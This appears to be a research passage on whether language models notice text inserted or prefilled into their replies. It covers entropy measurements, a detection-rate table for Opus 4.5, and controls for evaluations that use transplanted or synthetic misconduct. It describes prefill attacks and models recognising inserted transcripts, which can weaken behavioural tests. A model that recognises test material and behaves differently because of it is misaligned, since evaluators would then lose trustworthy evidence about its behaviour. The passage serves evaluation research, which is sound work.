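A model can also respond to text it did not write without being able to report it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the *entropy* of models' predictions, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which is low when a model is confident about what comes next. Chat models were more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, even when both answered the same question. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The two large base models showed almost no difference.

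Even a few words can have this effect. Llama-3.1-70B chooses a topic before it starts to write. If a user asks it to think of a food and someone prefills "Haggis is", its predictions stay less certain over the next few hundred tokens than if the user had asked about haggis.

The same model can report that someone prefilled its reply, but it uses a different mechanism to do so. When G. and Lindsey replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those for a question about haggis, it stopped reporting the prefill, even when they made the swap after it had finished replying. The part of the swap that tracked surprise and entropy did not affect whether it reported the prefill. The model's behaviour may therefore have shifted even if it says it wrote the text, so an evaluator can't rule out a problem by asking it.

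### Controls for inserted text

This problem arises when researchers use inserted text to predict what a model would do after its own words. In the experiments that transplanted another model's reasoning, for example, a recipient that recognised the text as foreign might have given it less weight than its own. Tests of prefilling attacks do not have this problem, because a real attacker's text is also foreign, and a model that notices it and refuses has resisted the attack.

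The most direct remedy is to use text that the tested model really produces. It isn't enough for the same model to have written it. In the main experiment of *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, the tested model itself wrote the standard insertions, on instructions to argue for a given option, and Opus 4.5 still flagged about a third of those in its reasoning and answers. When it first saw five of its ordinary replies to imitate, detection fell sharply:

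| Place of the inserted text | Standard insertion | Imitating its ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Resistance fell by less, which is expected if it depends mainly on preference. Having another model imitate the style is a poor substitute. In the test with replaced replies, several models treated these imitations as slightly more suspicious than other text they had not written.

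For misconduct, the ideal is a genuine sample of the model misbehaving. Such samples are rare, so collecting enough of them may be feasible for short replies but is hardly feasible for agents that work for hours. Evaluators could collect a few genuine cases and check whether the model continues the misconduct about as often as it does in synthetic cases.

Where that isn't possible, other controls can at least show how large the problem is:

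- Insert harmless foreign text, to separate the effect of its authorship from that of its content.
- Ask the same question about the model's own untouched transcripts, to find models that disown everything.
- Read the raw requests sent to the model, since a viewer can hide tags.
- Report detection and resistance separately, with more than one wording of the question.

Evaluators could also compare how the model continues transcripts it calls foreign with how it continues those it accepts as its own. If it stops equally often in both groups, explicit recognition probably isn't what makes it pass, although the entropy results mean a subtler effect is still possible.

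The researchers want developers to measure whether a model notices inserted text before they release it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but this measures whether the model goes along with inserted text, not whether it notices it. Outsiders can't supply the missing measurement for the newest Claude models, because those models reject partial replies. Outsiders can still insert complete earlier replies, but Opus 4.5 noticed those the least.
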